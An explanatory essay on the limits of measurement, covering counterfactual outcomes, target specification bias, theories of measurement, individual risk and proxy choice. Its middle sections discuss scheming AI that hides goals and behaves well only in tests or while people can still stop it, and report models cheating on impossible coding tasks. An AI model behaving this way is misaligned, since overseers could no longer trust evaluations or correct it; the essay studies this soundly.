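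Even when measurement is cheap, researchers still have to choose a construct and define it. One might count articles that contain certain words, another might ask a language model whether an article conveys uncertainty, and a third might include only federal policy. Experts can check how faithfully a model applies a definition, but their labels can't show which definition to use. A model can also draft dozens of definitions, but Dell and Rambachan think that choosing among them takes theory and knowledge of the subject. Writing the definition down probably matters more than it used to, because a team that can afford hundreds of measures instead of one has to explain why it picked the one it did.

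### Outcomes of decisions that nobody took

An unread newspaper article is missing a label that an expert could supply in a few minutes. Dell and Rambachan note that statisticians use closely related methods for counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened to a case under a decision that nobody took. Nobody can obtain this missing data.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard notation. *Y*(1) is the outcome if somebody takes a given decision, and *Y*(0) is the outcome if they don't. For a patient whom doctors might send to intensive care, *Y*(1) is whether she would die there and *Y*(0) is whether she would die if they sent her home. The effect of intensive care on her is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Doctors can do only one of the two, so they observe only one of the values. Statisticians call this the fundamental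 problem of causal inference.

A patient with a mild recurring complaint, such as a headache, could take a pill one day and nothing the next, and compare the results. The comparison is valid only if the two headaches are alike, and it is impossible when the outcome is death.

The problem affects many systems that help make decisions about people. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes child welfare hotlines, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The staff want to know how much danger a child will be in if they do nothing. But an investigation can lead to help for the family, which lowers the risk. If developers train a program on what happened to past families without allowing for this, it will rate the families who gained most from help as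 low-risk, and staff who follow it will leave similar families without help.

Lenders also lack some outcomes, because they see repayments only from people whose loans they approved. More records of approved loans would not fill the gap, but a bank could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accept any losses as the cost of the data. For future applicants, this is largely a resource limit. But no one can observe whether a particular woman the bank refused last year would have repaid that loan.

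### The pneumonia model

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses a well-known medical case to show what can go wrong. In the mid-1990s, Rich Caruana was a graduate student on a team developing programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. He trained a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical settings) on records of who had died. It reached an AUC of 0.86, which means that, given a randomly chosen patient who died and another who survived, there is an 86% chance that the network gave the higher risk to the one who died.

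A second program, which produced readable rules, learned from the same data the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The doctors could explain this. They considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in serious danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. If a hospital had used these predictions to decide whom to admit, it might have sent asthmatics home.

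Tal writes that Caruana's model rated asthmatics as low-risk. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the team couldn't read the network's workings and only inferred that it had learned that asthma lowers risk, because a simpler program had learned that rule. They could have corrected that one error, but they worried about similar ones they hadn't found. For example, doctors might also give pregnant women extra care, which would make pregnancy look protective. So the team never used the network on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose AUC was only 0.77 on one set of data. It had learned the asthma rule too, but they could see the rule and change it.

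In 2015 Caruana and colleagues applied a newer method for building readable models to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if untreated and 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die if untreated. The hospital sends every asthmatic to intensive care and everyone else home. The recorded death rates are then 5% for asthmatics and 10% for the others, so asthmatics look safer, though they are twice as likely to die without treatment. If the hospital relied on these rates and sent 1,000 asthmatics home, 200 would die instead of 50.

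The error would remain even if the records counted every death and every case of asthma were correctly diagnosed. Ten million more records from the same hospital would bring the estimate closer to 5%, because every asthmatic in the data received intensive care. Testing the model on held-back records would not expose the error either, since a predicted risk of 5% would be accurate for the asthmatics in them.

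### Target specification bias

Tal calls this target specification bias, which arises when the labels do not match the target variable as decision makers define it. The doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care, but the labels recorded deaths under the care patients actually received. In label bias, by contrast, the labels misrepresent what happened, for instance because a test missed a disease. Target specification bias is also broader than the bias from using one kind of property as a proxy for another, such as the cost of care for the severity of an illness. The pneumonia labels recorded deaths, the outcome the doctors cared about, so choosing better labels would not have been enough.

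To correct the bias, somebody has to specify what should stay equal in the imagined situation, and there may be more than one sensible answer. Suppose the example also includes some patients with advanced cancer, and intensive care helps asthmatics substantially but everyone else only slightly.

| Patients | Die at home, *Y*(0) | Die in intensive care, *Y*(1) | Where the hospital treats them | Recorded deaths | Lives saved per 100 by intensive care |
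|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 5% | Intensive care | 5% | 15 |
| Advanced cancer | 50% | 49% | Home | 50% | 1 |
| Others | 10% | 9% | Home | 10% | 1 |

A model that predicts recorded deaths ranks asthmatics last for a bed. A model of the risk patients would face at home without treatment ranks cancer patients first, and a model of the benefit of intensive care ranks asthmatics first. Liu and colleagues distinguish these three targets and say that developers most often use recorded outcomes. They think there are sometimes good reasons to choose the risk without treatment, since people may want to help those in greatest need, but that institutions should discuss the choice openly.

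Tal compares the problem to measuring time. Scientists define the second by the radiation from an undisturbed caesium atom, a condition no laboratory can create. Metrologists, who study measurement, therefore don't regard any atomic clock as perfectly accurate. They may vary the density of the atoms in a clock and use theory to predict its frequency at zero density, then count the uncertainty of that prediction as part of the clock's error. So people can sometimes estimate a quantity very accurately even when it is defined by impossible conditions. Hospitals have much weaker theories to work with, because whether a patient gets intensive care can depend on her age, her income and what she agrees to. Tal concludes that correcting the bias requires medical knowledge as well as data.

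### What trials, adjustment and bounds recover

Randomising treatment is the most reliable way to estimate its average effect. If doctors tossed a coin to decide whether each asthmatic went home or to intensive care, the two groups would be alike on average, so about 20% of those sent home would die, compared with 5% of those in intensive care. The difference of 15 percentage points is the average treatment effect, the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). But the trial would lead to deaths that doctors already know how to prevent. In a talk called *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) noted that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical. Randomisation is easier to defend for borderline patients, when doctors don't know which treatment is better.

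Without a trial, researchers can compare similar patients whom doctors treated differently, perhaps at another hospital, and adjust for the recorded differences between them. Liu and colleagues list the assumptions this requires. Every type of patient must have had some chance of either treatment, which is false if all asthmatics go to intensive care. One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. The data must also include everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes, and researchers cannot verify this from the data alone. Suppose another hospital sends home only those asthmatics who look well, and 8% of them die. If nobody recorded how they looked, a researcher would underestimate what share of asthmatics would die if all were sent home.

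When these assumptions hold, developers can train a model to predict the average *Y*(0) for patients with given characteristics. Such a model would have given the pneumonia team most of what it needed, because an admission rule depends on averages. If the data lack some factor that influenced the decisions, Coston and colleagues say that researchers can still estimate bounds. These are the highest and lowest values consistent with the data and with a stated limit on how much the missing factor matters.

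Even a perfect trial cannot show how a treatment affects each individual. Suppose 1,000 asthmatics go home, of whom 200 die, and 1,000 go to intensive care, of whom 50 die. Intensive care might save 150 people in every 1,000 and harm nobody. It might also save 200 and kill 50 who would have survived at home, perhaps through infections caught in hospital. Both possibilities produce the same death rates. A larger trial would estimate those rates more precisely, but the number harmed could still be anything from 0 to 50 per 1,000. According to the 2023 paper *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit*, trials also cannot determine the probability that a treatment benefits someone unless researchers make "strong, untestable assumptions".

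More detailed information can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest possible bounds on the share of people a decision harms, and shows that these bounds narrow as researchers divide people by more characteristics. Suppose each arm of the trial has 100 frail patients, of whom 30 die in the intensive care arm and 10 die in the home arm. Intensive care must then harm at least 20 of every 100 frail patients, so the overall range shrinks from 0–50 to 20–50 per 1,000.

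A different kind of data can also help. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) discusses an example in which trial data alone gave a lower bound of 0 on the probability of harm. Adding data from outside the trial narrowed the probability to exactly 0.21. The *Rejoinder* attributes this precision to hidden deterministic features of the example, so researchers shouldn't expect it in general.

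### An outcome too dangerous to observe

Some variables are hard to observe because measuring them could cause a disaster. Developers would like to know in advance whether a highly capable AI would misbehave if it had the power to do serious harm. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI (how well its goals and behaviour match what people intend) is "not directly measurable", because nobody can safely give it that power and watch what it does.

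Researchers therefore rely on proxies. They test whether a model answers honestly, search its internal activity for signs of deception, and experiment on weaker models they have deliberately given a flaw. They then have to judge what the results imply about the AI they care about.

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan to hand more and more of this research to AI agents. Under the plan, people and agents would estimate the probability that each new generation of AI is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective) before its release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the resulting assessments could be convincing but badly mistaken, even if the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

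The argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they cannot write down how they know. Others are hard to check because human judgement about them is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues include many judgements in alignment research among these. Agents trained on such judgements will learn their flaws too.

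Combining evidence is one of these tasks. Suppose ten studies look for signs of scheming in a model that is scheming, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study fail. The chance that all ten miss the scheming is then slightly over 10%, and adding a hundred more studies that rely on the same theory would barely reduce it.

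Scientists have often corrected mistakes like this through trial and error. In the nineteenth century many physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot count on this process, because an overconfident assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anybody finds the error.

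One possible remedy is generalisation, or training agents on tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks they can't. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. But if people can't judge the new tests, they can't directly check whether the skill has carried over. And if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn the wrong thing.

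The other remedy is scalable oversight, which uses procedures to help people judge work they could not otherwise assess. For instance, two AI systems might debate a claim until their disagreement comes down to a point that a person can check. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions these procedures produce would still be difficult to judge. Existing procedures also have no good way to combine many uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the procedures on questions that experts can answer but the human judges cannot, so that the experts can tell whether the judges reached the right answer.

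### Whether a larger budget would help

There is a good argument that this is really a resource limit. Developers can restart the same AI from the same state and put it in two different situations, which no doctor can do with a patient. They can also observe a lot of misbehaviour safely. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. With enough money, developers could build very realistic simulations of a bank or a power grid and run an AI in them millions of times. They could also fund research on interpreting the AI's internal activity. If that research succeeded, they might find out what the AI would do without giving it the opportunity to do it.

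However, running more of today's tests would not be enough. An AI that could tell a simulation from real use might behave well only in the simulation, and then more good results would not be more reassuring. Better simulations would make this less likely, but developers would still have to judge whether they had fooled an AI that might be more capable than they are. Bowkis and colleagues say that researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on models weaker than people, whose misbehaviour is often easy to spot, and that the methods may not work on stronger models.

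So a larger budget would remove part of the limit, by letting developers observe how an AI behaves in more of the situations they can safely stage. How it would behave with real power is a limit of observation for now, at least before release. People could observe this behavior by giving the AI that power, whereas they can never observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. But they might then be unable to undo the harm the AI caused.

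Developers might try to get around this as metrologists do with atomic clocks, by measuring under conditions they can create and extrapolating to conditions they can't. They could give an AI gradually more access and money, record how often it misbehaves at each step, and extend the trend. For clocks, a well-tested theory describes how the frequency changes with the density of the atoms. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's behaviour changes with its power, and the change might be sudden. A scheming AI would have reason to behave well while people could still stop it, so its record up to that point might look the same as a safe AI's.

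## Whether every goal has a quantity to measure

How an AI would behave with real power is a definite matter, even if nobody can safely find out. Some goals may lack even that. If two careful people know everything about a chatbot's reply and still disagree about how good it is, there may be no true amount of quality for either of them to get wrong. The argument for ontological limits makes this thought general:

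1. To measure an attribute is to represent a definite structure that it has.
2. Some goals have no single such structure.
3. So no budget can buy a measurement of those goals, only a measurement of something that replaces them.

The replacement may still be useful, but more money would not bring a team closer to the goal's true value, because no such value would exist. Philosophers and psychologists have disputed both premises.

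### Why the lengths of rods add up

"Structure" has an exact meaning in the representational theory of measurement, which *Measurement in Science* describes as the most influential mathematical theory of the subject. The theory starts with what people can do before they have any numbers. They can hold two straight rods side by side to see which is longer, and they can lay rods end to end to make a longer one. To measure length is to give each rod a number *m* that mirrors both facts:

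*m*(*a*) ≥ *m*(*b*) exactly when rod *a* is at least as long as rod *b*

*m*(*a* joined to *b*) = *m*(*a*) + *m*(*b*)

Someone can measure a set of rods by cutting many copies of a short rod, calling its length 1, and counting how many copies laid end to end match each of the other rods. This works only because rods behave in certain ways. If *a* is longer than *b*, and *b* is longer than *c*, then *a* is longer than *c*. Joining *a* to *b* gives the same length as joining *b* to *a*, and joining equal rods to two others leaves the longer one longer. Enough copies of the short rod, laid end to end, will also be longer than any other rod. From assumptions like these, mathematicians proved that suitable numbers exist and that only the choice of unit is arbitrary. Adding the numbers then corresponds to joining the rods, so a rod of length 3 joined to one of length 4 has length 7.

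Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, contrasts this with the hardness of minerals. Geologists can order minerals from softest to hardest, but they have no procedure for combining the hardness of two minerals, so the hardness scale is only ordinal.

The quality of a chatbot's replies looks more like hardness than length. People can often tell which of two replies is better, but pasting two mediocre replies together doesn't make a good one. Quality could still be a quantity, because temperature is one and doesn't add up this way either. Mixing two buckets of water at 30°C gives water at 30°C, not 60°C.

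### Testing for a quantity without joining anything

Psychometricians, who design tests of abilities and personality traits, routinely add up people's answers and average the totals. *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (Michell, 2000) argues that they have never seriously tested whether abilities and traits are quantities. Michell does not object to scientists provisionally accepting a hypothesis that they don't yet know how to test. He calls a science pathological only when its practitioners also ignore or disguise the lack of a test. He thinks psychometricians disguise it with a definition of measurement so loose that any test score qualifies. *Thorndike's Credo* (Michell, 2020) traces their confidence to a maxim from 1918, "All that exists, exists in some amount and can be measured".

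A test for whether an attribute is a measurable quantity has existed since 1964, when R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published their theory of conjoint measurement. It applies when two attributes jointly affect a third, as temperature and pressure affect the volume of a gas. The experimenter only needs to tell which of two volumes is larger. Suppose she finds that warming a gas from temperature A to temperature B exactly offsets a certain rise in pressure, keeping the volume the same, and that warming it from B to C offsets the same rise. The two steps in temperature then have equal effects on volume, and she has compared them without using a thermometer or joining anything together.

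The method can also show that no such scale exists. Suppose judges rank replies that have low, medium or high accuracy and low, medium or high clarity. They make three judgements:

- A reply with low accuracy and medium clarity is better than one with medium accuracy and low clarity.
- A reply with medium accuracy and high clarity is better than one with high accuracy and medium clarity.
- A reply with high accuracy and low clarity is better than one with low accuracy and high clarity.

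The first judgement implies that raising clarity from low to medium is worth more than raising accuracy from low to medium. The second implies the same for going from medium to high. Raising clarity from low to high should then be worth more than raising accuracy from low to high, but the third judgement implies the opposite. No numbers for accuracy and clarity can add up to a score that matches all three judgements, so any weighted sum will misrepresent what these judges think. A single set of judgements might contain a mistake, but if the pattern persists, the assumption that the two qualities add up is wrong.

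Luce and Tukey's method therefore supports the first premise while making the second a question for research. According to *Measurement in Science*, Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell in 2004 that psychometricians already carry out such research indirectly, by checking whether their statistical models fit the data. One of the simplest is the Rasch model:

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = ability − difficulty

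*P* is the probability that a person answers a question correctly, and the odds of a correct answer are *P*/(1 − *P*). The model implies that the ratio between two people's odds is the same for every question. If Ann's odds are 8 to 1 on an easy question and Ben's are 4 to 1, Ann's should also be twice Ben's on a hard one, for example 1 to 1 when Ben's are 1 to 2. Results that break this pattern count against the model. METR's time-horizon curve has a similar form, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty.

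In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) replied that his charge of pathological science concerned psychometricians, not their models. He has also disputed that a good fit to the Rasch model is enough to show that an attribute is quantitative.

### When differences cannot be compared

One scale of functional independence in elderly people lists twelve abilities, including climbing stairs, bathing, walking and bladder control, which people tend to lose in a typical order. Researchers have reported that the Rasch model fits data from this scale. But Michell thinks the difference between being able and unable to climb stairs differs in kind from the difference between being able and unable to bathe, so neither difference is larger than the other, and they aren't equal. He makes the same argument about mathematical ability, because hard problems require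 different knowledge and strategies from easy ones, not just more of the same.

Larroulet Philippi stresses in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed* that Michell's claim is much stronger than the usual complaint that questionnaires are crude. Someone may know that one crowd was larger than another without knowing by how many people, but there is still an exact difference that a careful count would reveal. On Michell's view, there is no exact difference between levels of functional independence, so a better questionnaire could not find one.

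Larroulet Philippi points out that Michell's reasoning implies more than Michell intends. Michell calls one person more independent than another if she can do everything the other can and at least one thing more. If one woman can climb stairs but not bathe, and another can bathe but not climb stairs, neither is more independent by this rule, but they aren't equally independent either, so independence doesn't even have a complete order. The same kind of partial order arises when one reply is better than another in some respects and worse in others.

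He also gives psychometricians a possible reply to Michell, who treats functional independence as only a collection of abilities. They can propose that some underlying attribute, such as general physical condition, helps to cause all of these abilities, and that this attribute is a quantity. Differences between the abilities would then not rule out measuring the attribute, just as the varied effects of heat on wax, water and skin don't rule out measuring temperature. But psychometricians have to show that the attribute exists and behaves like a quantity, and according to Larroulet Philippi, most researchers have not done so.

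### Letting the procedure define the concept

Operationalists avoid the question by denying that an attribute needs a structure of its own. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length is whatever someone finds by laying rods end to end. "Reply quality" would be whatever a particular panel of raters produces by following particular instructions, with no underlying amount that the panel could get wrong.

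The drawback of operationalism is that every measurement procedure defines a new concept. Bridgman accepted that length measured with rulers and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses are strictly two concepts, although he allowed them to share a name where their results agree within experimental error. That exception helps little with many AI benchmarks. For example, METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways and got widely different time horizons. An operationalist would have to treat these as correct measurements of three different things, and could not ask which comes closest to the model's real ability.

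Operationalism also makes a procedure correct by definition. If employee quality meant average salary, nobody could object that the average misses good staff who bargain badly. Yet people make that objection and the employer understands it, so they must all mean something more by "quality". An operationalist can accept the number, but only by giving up the goal that made the employer want one.

S. S. Stevens, who classified the types of scale, defined measurement more loosely, as the "assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". He counted any consistent assignment that isn't random, though he thought some were better than others. In one of his examples, people's reports of sounds followed a simple law, that loudness equals volume times density, and he took that regularity as a reason to use a ratio scale.

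Under Stevens's definition, the salary tool measures employee quality, and so would a tool that counted the letters in each person's surname. The definition avoids the conclusion only because calling something a measurement now claims much less. Stevens also says that a scale should reveal regularities, and this requirement is the useful part of his view. For example, a team can check, without settling what quality is, whether its quality scores predict which replies customers act on. If the scores do predict this, the team has learned something about customers, though perhaps not about quality.

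### Attributes that cause their readings

Realists about measurement think that to measure is to learn about a structure that exists whether or not anyone measures it. They argue that this explains why different methods often agree and why newer instruments tend to be more accurate than older ones. If length were defined only by a measuring procedure, it would be hard to say what makes one ruler more accurate than another.

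Borsboom applies realism to latent variables, the unobserved attributes that psychologists infer from test results. *Measurement in Science* reports that he considers a test valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. A reading test might meet them too, if better reading ability causes people to give more correct answers.

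The causal condition is harder to meet when the indicators make up the concept. Long lives, schooling and income are all or part of what people mean by human development, rather than effects of a separate quantity. Similarly, accuracy and clarity are part of what makes a reply good, and no separate amount of goodness produces them. For goals of this kind, Borsboom's realism supports the second premise, since nothing exists for the test to detect beyond the indicators and the weights somebody chose.

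Realism is harder for the sceptic to reject when the goal is narrower. Some mechanism inside a language model plausibly causes its right and wrong answers when it adds four-digit numbers. A developer who can find that mechanism and use it to predict the model's mistakes has a good reason to say that an addition test measures something real.

### How temperature became a quantity

Four hundred years ago, a sceptic might have said about temperature what Michell says about functional independence. People could tell hot from cold, but they had no units, and different ways of judging warmth could give different results. Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, which Tal summarises, describes how that changed.

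Early scientists needed a theory of how a thermometer's fluid expands with temperature to know whether the thermometer worked, but they needed a working thermometer to test such a theory. Suppose a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer both read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but in the same warm water one reads 50 and the other 44. At least one of the fluids doesn't expand evenly, but nobody can tell which without a third thermometer, and the same doubt applies to that one. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard.

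On Chang's account, scientists got out of the circle gradually. They began with the rough sense of hot and cold and built thermoscopes, devices that showed which of two things was hotter but gave no numbers. Because thermoscopes mostly agreed with people's sensations, scientists came to trust them over sensation where the two conflicted. They then used more precise instruments to test theories of heat, and used the improved theories to build better instruments. In the mid-nineteenth century they chose the expansion of air as their standard, partly by convention and partly because experiments had shown that some fluids gave more reproducible results than others.

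This history supports what *Measurement in Science* calls model-based accounts, which Tal defends. On these accounts, a reading such as the height of a mercury column is only a fact about the instrument. To infer the bath's temperature from it, scientists need a model of how the bath, instrument and surroundings interact. The measurement succeeds if the resulting values fit the relevant theory and different instruments and models give consistent results. Scientists can assume that temperature is a quantity without first observing its structure, build on that assumption, and give it up if the results don't cohere.

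The strength of earthquakes is a closer parallel to most human goals. Before 1935, seismologists mainly graded earthquakes by a mixture of effects, such as general panic, falling plaster and cracks in the ground. These effects are as varied as the abilities in Michell's scale. Charles Richter proposed that a single quantity, magnitude, causes a particular kind of seismometer to swing further for some earthquakes than for others, after allowing for distance and other factors. Larroulet Philippi notes that the proposal was specific enough that it could have been proved wrong. If it was right, stations in different places should assign the same earthquake the same magnitude. And if one earthquake makes the seismometer swing ten times as far as another does at 100 km, it should also do so at 300 km, although both swings will be smaller.

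Richter reduced the influence of other factors by using only earthquakes in Southern California. When he and others extended the scale, they found problems that led to better scales. The Lexile programme for measuring reading ability has tried something similar by defining a text's difficulty in terms of sentence length and word rarity. Larroulet Philippi considers such programmes exceptions in the human sciences.

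So any present limit on measurement may not be permanent. But Michell replies that temperature's success does not show that everything that comes in degrees is a quantity, and historians give less attention to the many attempts at measurement that failed. Tal doubts that questionnaires on well-being can develop as thermometers did, because what they ought to measure depends partly on ethical considerations, which vary with the context.

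Instruments can also agree with each other without measuring what people originally meant, so agreement may not be enough to count as success. A defender of the argument could say that scientists replaced the everyday idea of warmth with a more manageable one, which would support the conclusion. On a winter morning a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, and scientists say the feeling is misleading. Few people minded, because they cared more about predicting when water boils or metal melts. But if engineers refined fairness until every instrument agreed, and a procedure then scored as fair even though most of the people subject to it thought it unjust, those people would have good reason to say that the engineers were measuring something other than fairness.

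### The range that a definition leaves open

Metrologists use the term "definitional uncertainty" for the spread of values left open by an incomplete definition. Suppose an engineer asks for the length of a steel rod about a metre long but doesn't specify the temperature. Steel expands by roughly 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so the rod's length changes by about 0.24 mm between 10°C and 30°C. An instrument accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre can measure the length at any moment, but it can't narrow the 0.24 mm range, because every length in that range fits the request.

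The same reasoning applies to the reply that scored 9 for correctness, 4 for clarity and 5 for brevity. Suppose the definition of a good reply requires only that correctness have between a third and three fifths of the weight, with the rest split equally between clarity and brevity. The overall score can then be anything from 6.0 to 7.2. Averaging the totals of more raters would reduce their random errors but would not narrow this range.

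When a definition leaves a range of values open, only a fuller definition can narrow that range. An engineer defining the length of a steel rod can add "at 20°C" and nobody objects, since any agreed temperature would do. For a contested concept such as fairness, each way of completing the definition favours one side of a real dispute. People can still agree on a definition for a particular purpose, but they are then choosing a meaning rather than discovering one the concept already had.

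An ontological limit matters only when definitional uncertainty leaves open acceptable definitions of the goal that lead to different decisions. If one reply scores higher than another under every acceptable weighting of the criteria, a developer choosing between them needs no further definition.

### One person's risk

Risk seems more likely than fairness or quality to be a definite quantity, and many AI systems report it as a single number. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) asks what it means to say that a particular man, Sam, has some risk of dying in the next twelve months. Suppose Sam is a younger smoker with a heart condition, and one model puts his risk at 10% while another puts it at 30%.

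Waiting a year will not settle which model is right. If Sam dies, the second model looks better because it gave his death three times the probability, but people with a 10% risk sometimes die. If he survives, that is the outcome both models rated more likely. Sam lives through the year only once, so there is no death rate for him to compare with either prediction.

Checking whether the models are well calibrated doesn't help either. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines a model as calibrated on a given set of cases if its predicted probabilities add up to the number of events in that set. In the invented data below, one model uses only age and the other only smoking.

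| Patients | Number | Deaths in a year | Death rate | Age model | Smoking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger smokers | 200 | 40 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Younger non-smokers | 800 | 60 | 7.5% | 10% | 13.75% |
| Older smokers | 200 | 80 | 40% | 24% | 30% |
| Older non-smokers | 800 | 160 | 20% | 24% | 13.75% |

Of the 1,000 younger patients, 100 died, so the age model's 10% is right for that group. Of the 400 smokers, 120 died, so the smoking model's 30% is right for smokers. Sam belongs to both groups. Any person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates don't show which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reports that valid medical methods can give the same person very different risks, and argues that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the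 members of a population.

Using both facts about Sam gives a risk of 20%, but Sam also has a job, a diet and a family history, and each further fact may change the figure again. Dawid considers whether the figure would eventually settle at a "deep" risk, given everything there is to know about Sam. He sees no clear reason to expect this and little evidence for it. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because each added fact shrinks the group of people who match Sam until only Sam is left. With enough detail about a coin toss, the probability of heads might become 0 or 1.

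Dawid then takes the opposite approach, starting with individual forecasts and testing them against how often the event happens in groups of cases. Ordinary calibration is too weak a test. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who always correctly says 0% or 100%. Checking only the odd-numbered days shows that the first forecaster is miscalibrated on those days, because it either always rains or never does. Dawid concludes that sufficiently strict tests lead to essentially unique individual risks, but only relative to a stated body of information, and that these risks usually can't be computed.

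"Sam's risk" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "the rod's length". His risk given his age and smoking has a definite value, which a larger study could estimate more precisely, but his risk with no information specified may have none. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Höltgen presumes that they looked up the rate among women with the same genetic mutation. Other doctors might have used a narrower group and given her a different figure, and neither figure would have been wrong.

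Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, agree that nobody can learn an individual's true probability from data. They imagine one world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another in which God decided at random, before time began, which days were certain to have rain. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart using weather records. So it is unclear whether Sam's true risk is a number that nobody can observe or isn't a number at all, and more data of the same kind would not help in either case.

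But they deny that two models can go on disagreeing about large numbers of people with equal support from the data. Their method has four steps:

1. Find a large group for whom one model's predictions are much higher than the other's.
2. Check how often the event actually happened in that group.
3. Correct whichever model was wrong, by shifting its predictions for the group to match the observed rate.
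4. Repeat until the models agree about nearly everyone.

The two models of heart patients disagree most about younger smokers. The age model predicts 20 deaths among the 200, and the smoking model predicts 60. Forty died. Chance alone would typically shift the death rate by only about three percentage points, so the data count strongly against both models. After correction, both models give Sam a 20% chance of dying. Each model's average squared error for the group, a standard measure of inaccuracy, falls from 0.17 to 0.16. Every correction reduces at least one model's error, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process soon ends.

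Roth and colleagues say the result shows that the models agree, not that they are right. A third model that considers exercise could put Sam's risk at 12% and create a new disagreement. The models may also still disagree about a few people. The researchers call one such person Kasey, who has little reason to care that the models agree about 99% of other people. They suggest sending these cases to a panel of experts, or giving Kasey the benefit of the doubt by using the more favourable prediction. Both are reasonable ways to decide how to treat Kasey when no measurement can settle his risk.

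The group figure is enough for many purposes. An insurer with 200 customers like Sam needs to know that about 40 will die, but not which ones. As Höltgen points out, calibration is useful to someone who cares equally about each case in the set. Sam cares far more about his own case, and the question of which group to put him in remains open.

### Which premise each position rejects

| Position | First premise: measuring represents a definite structure | Second premise: some goals have no single structure |
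|---|---|---|
| Bridgman's operationalism | Rejects it: the procedure supplies the meaning | Has no need of it |
| Stevens's definition | Rejects it: consistent rules are enough | Has no need of it |
| Michell | Accepts it | Accepts it for many psychological attributes |
| Luce and Tukey's conjoint measurement | Accepts it | Leaves it to be tested for each attribute |
| Borsboom's realism | Accepts it | Rejects it where one real attribute causes the results |
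| Model-based accounts | Revise it: scientists may assume a structure and test it later | Leave it open |
| Chang's history of temperature | Fits the revised version | Casts doubt on it as a permanent verdict |
| Dawid | Does not address it | Accepts it, in effect, for risk with no stated information |
| Roth and colleagues | Do not address it | Leave it open for individuals, but show that data can settle large disagreements |

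The argument is strongest for goals such as fairness and overall quality, whose parts people weigh differently for good reasons. Rejecting the first premise helps little with these goals, because a team still has no assurance that its number measures the goal. The second premise is much weaker for narrow abilities and for risks with a stated body of information. In those cases, a team with poor results should try to build a better instrument before blaming the nature of the goal.

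## How the choice of proxy changes decisions

Even when a goal can't be measured exactly, some proxies for it are better than others, and the choice among them can decide who gets help. Health need, for example, has no unit of measurement, but insurers already have records of medical bills in dollars, so many American health systems use future medical costs as a proxy for need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied how this choice affected Black and White patients in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

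### A programme for patients with complex needs

The hospital in the study ran a high-risk care management programme, which gave patients with complex needs extra help from dedicated nurses and more appointments with primary care doctors. Such programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to give the places to the patients who will benefit most. This hospital used a commercial algorithm to find them. By industry estimates, health systems apply similar tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

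The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications, costs, age and sex, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. If a score was above the 55th, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

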